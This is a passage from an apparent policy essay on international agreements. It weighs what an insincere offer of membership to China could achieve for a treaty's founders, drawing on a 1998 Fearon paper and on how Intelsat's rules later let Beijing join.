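### What an insincere offer could achieve

Some founders might offer China a seat without intending it to be filled. The offer could reassure allies and neutral countries that joining would not mean taking sides against Beijing. South Korea or Kazakhstan could defend membership more easily if the treaty contained an invitation to China. The founders could also blame China for its absence, and their leaders could show voters that they had tried to include it.

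Fearon predicted this kind of behaviour in a 1998 paper. When governments think they cannot monitor or enforce a deal, he expects them to avoid bargaining, discuss how to make enforcement possible, or "commit" to vague agreements for political purposes. He notes that some vague agreements provide a framework for later talks, so an empty offer could still give both sides a forum.

China would probably recognize an insincere offer, since the founders give up nothing by announcing a welcome without terms. The offer might reassure allies for a time, but they could also see from the treaty that it was insincere. If a founder refused China after it had met the conditions, every later promise the club made would be less credible. An insincere offer is therefore most useful while China shows no interest in accepting it. If China asked for terms, the founders would have to negotiate or admit that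 they had not meant the offer.

An offer can also extend to a country that its makers did not intend to invite. Intelsat's founders were not inviting Beijing in 1964, when Taiwan still held China's place in the International Telecommunication Union. But they had committed to letting any member of the union join, so Beijing could join Intelsat once it had taken over China's place there.
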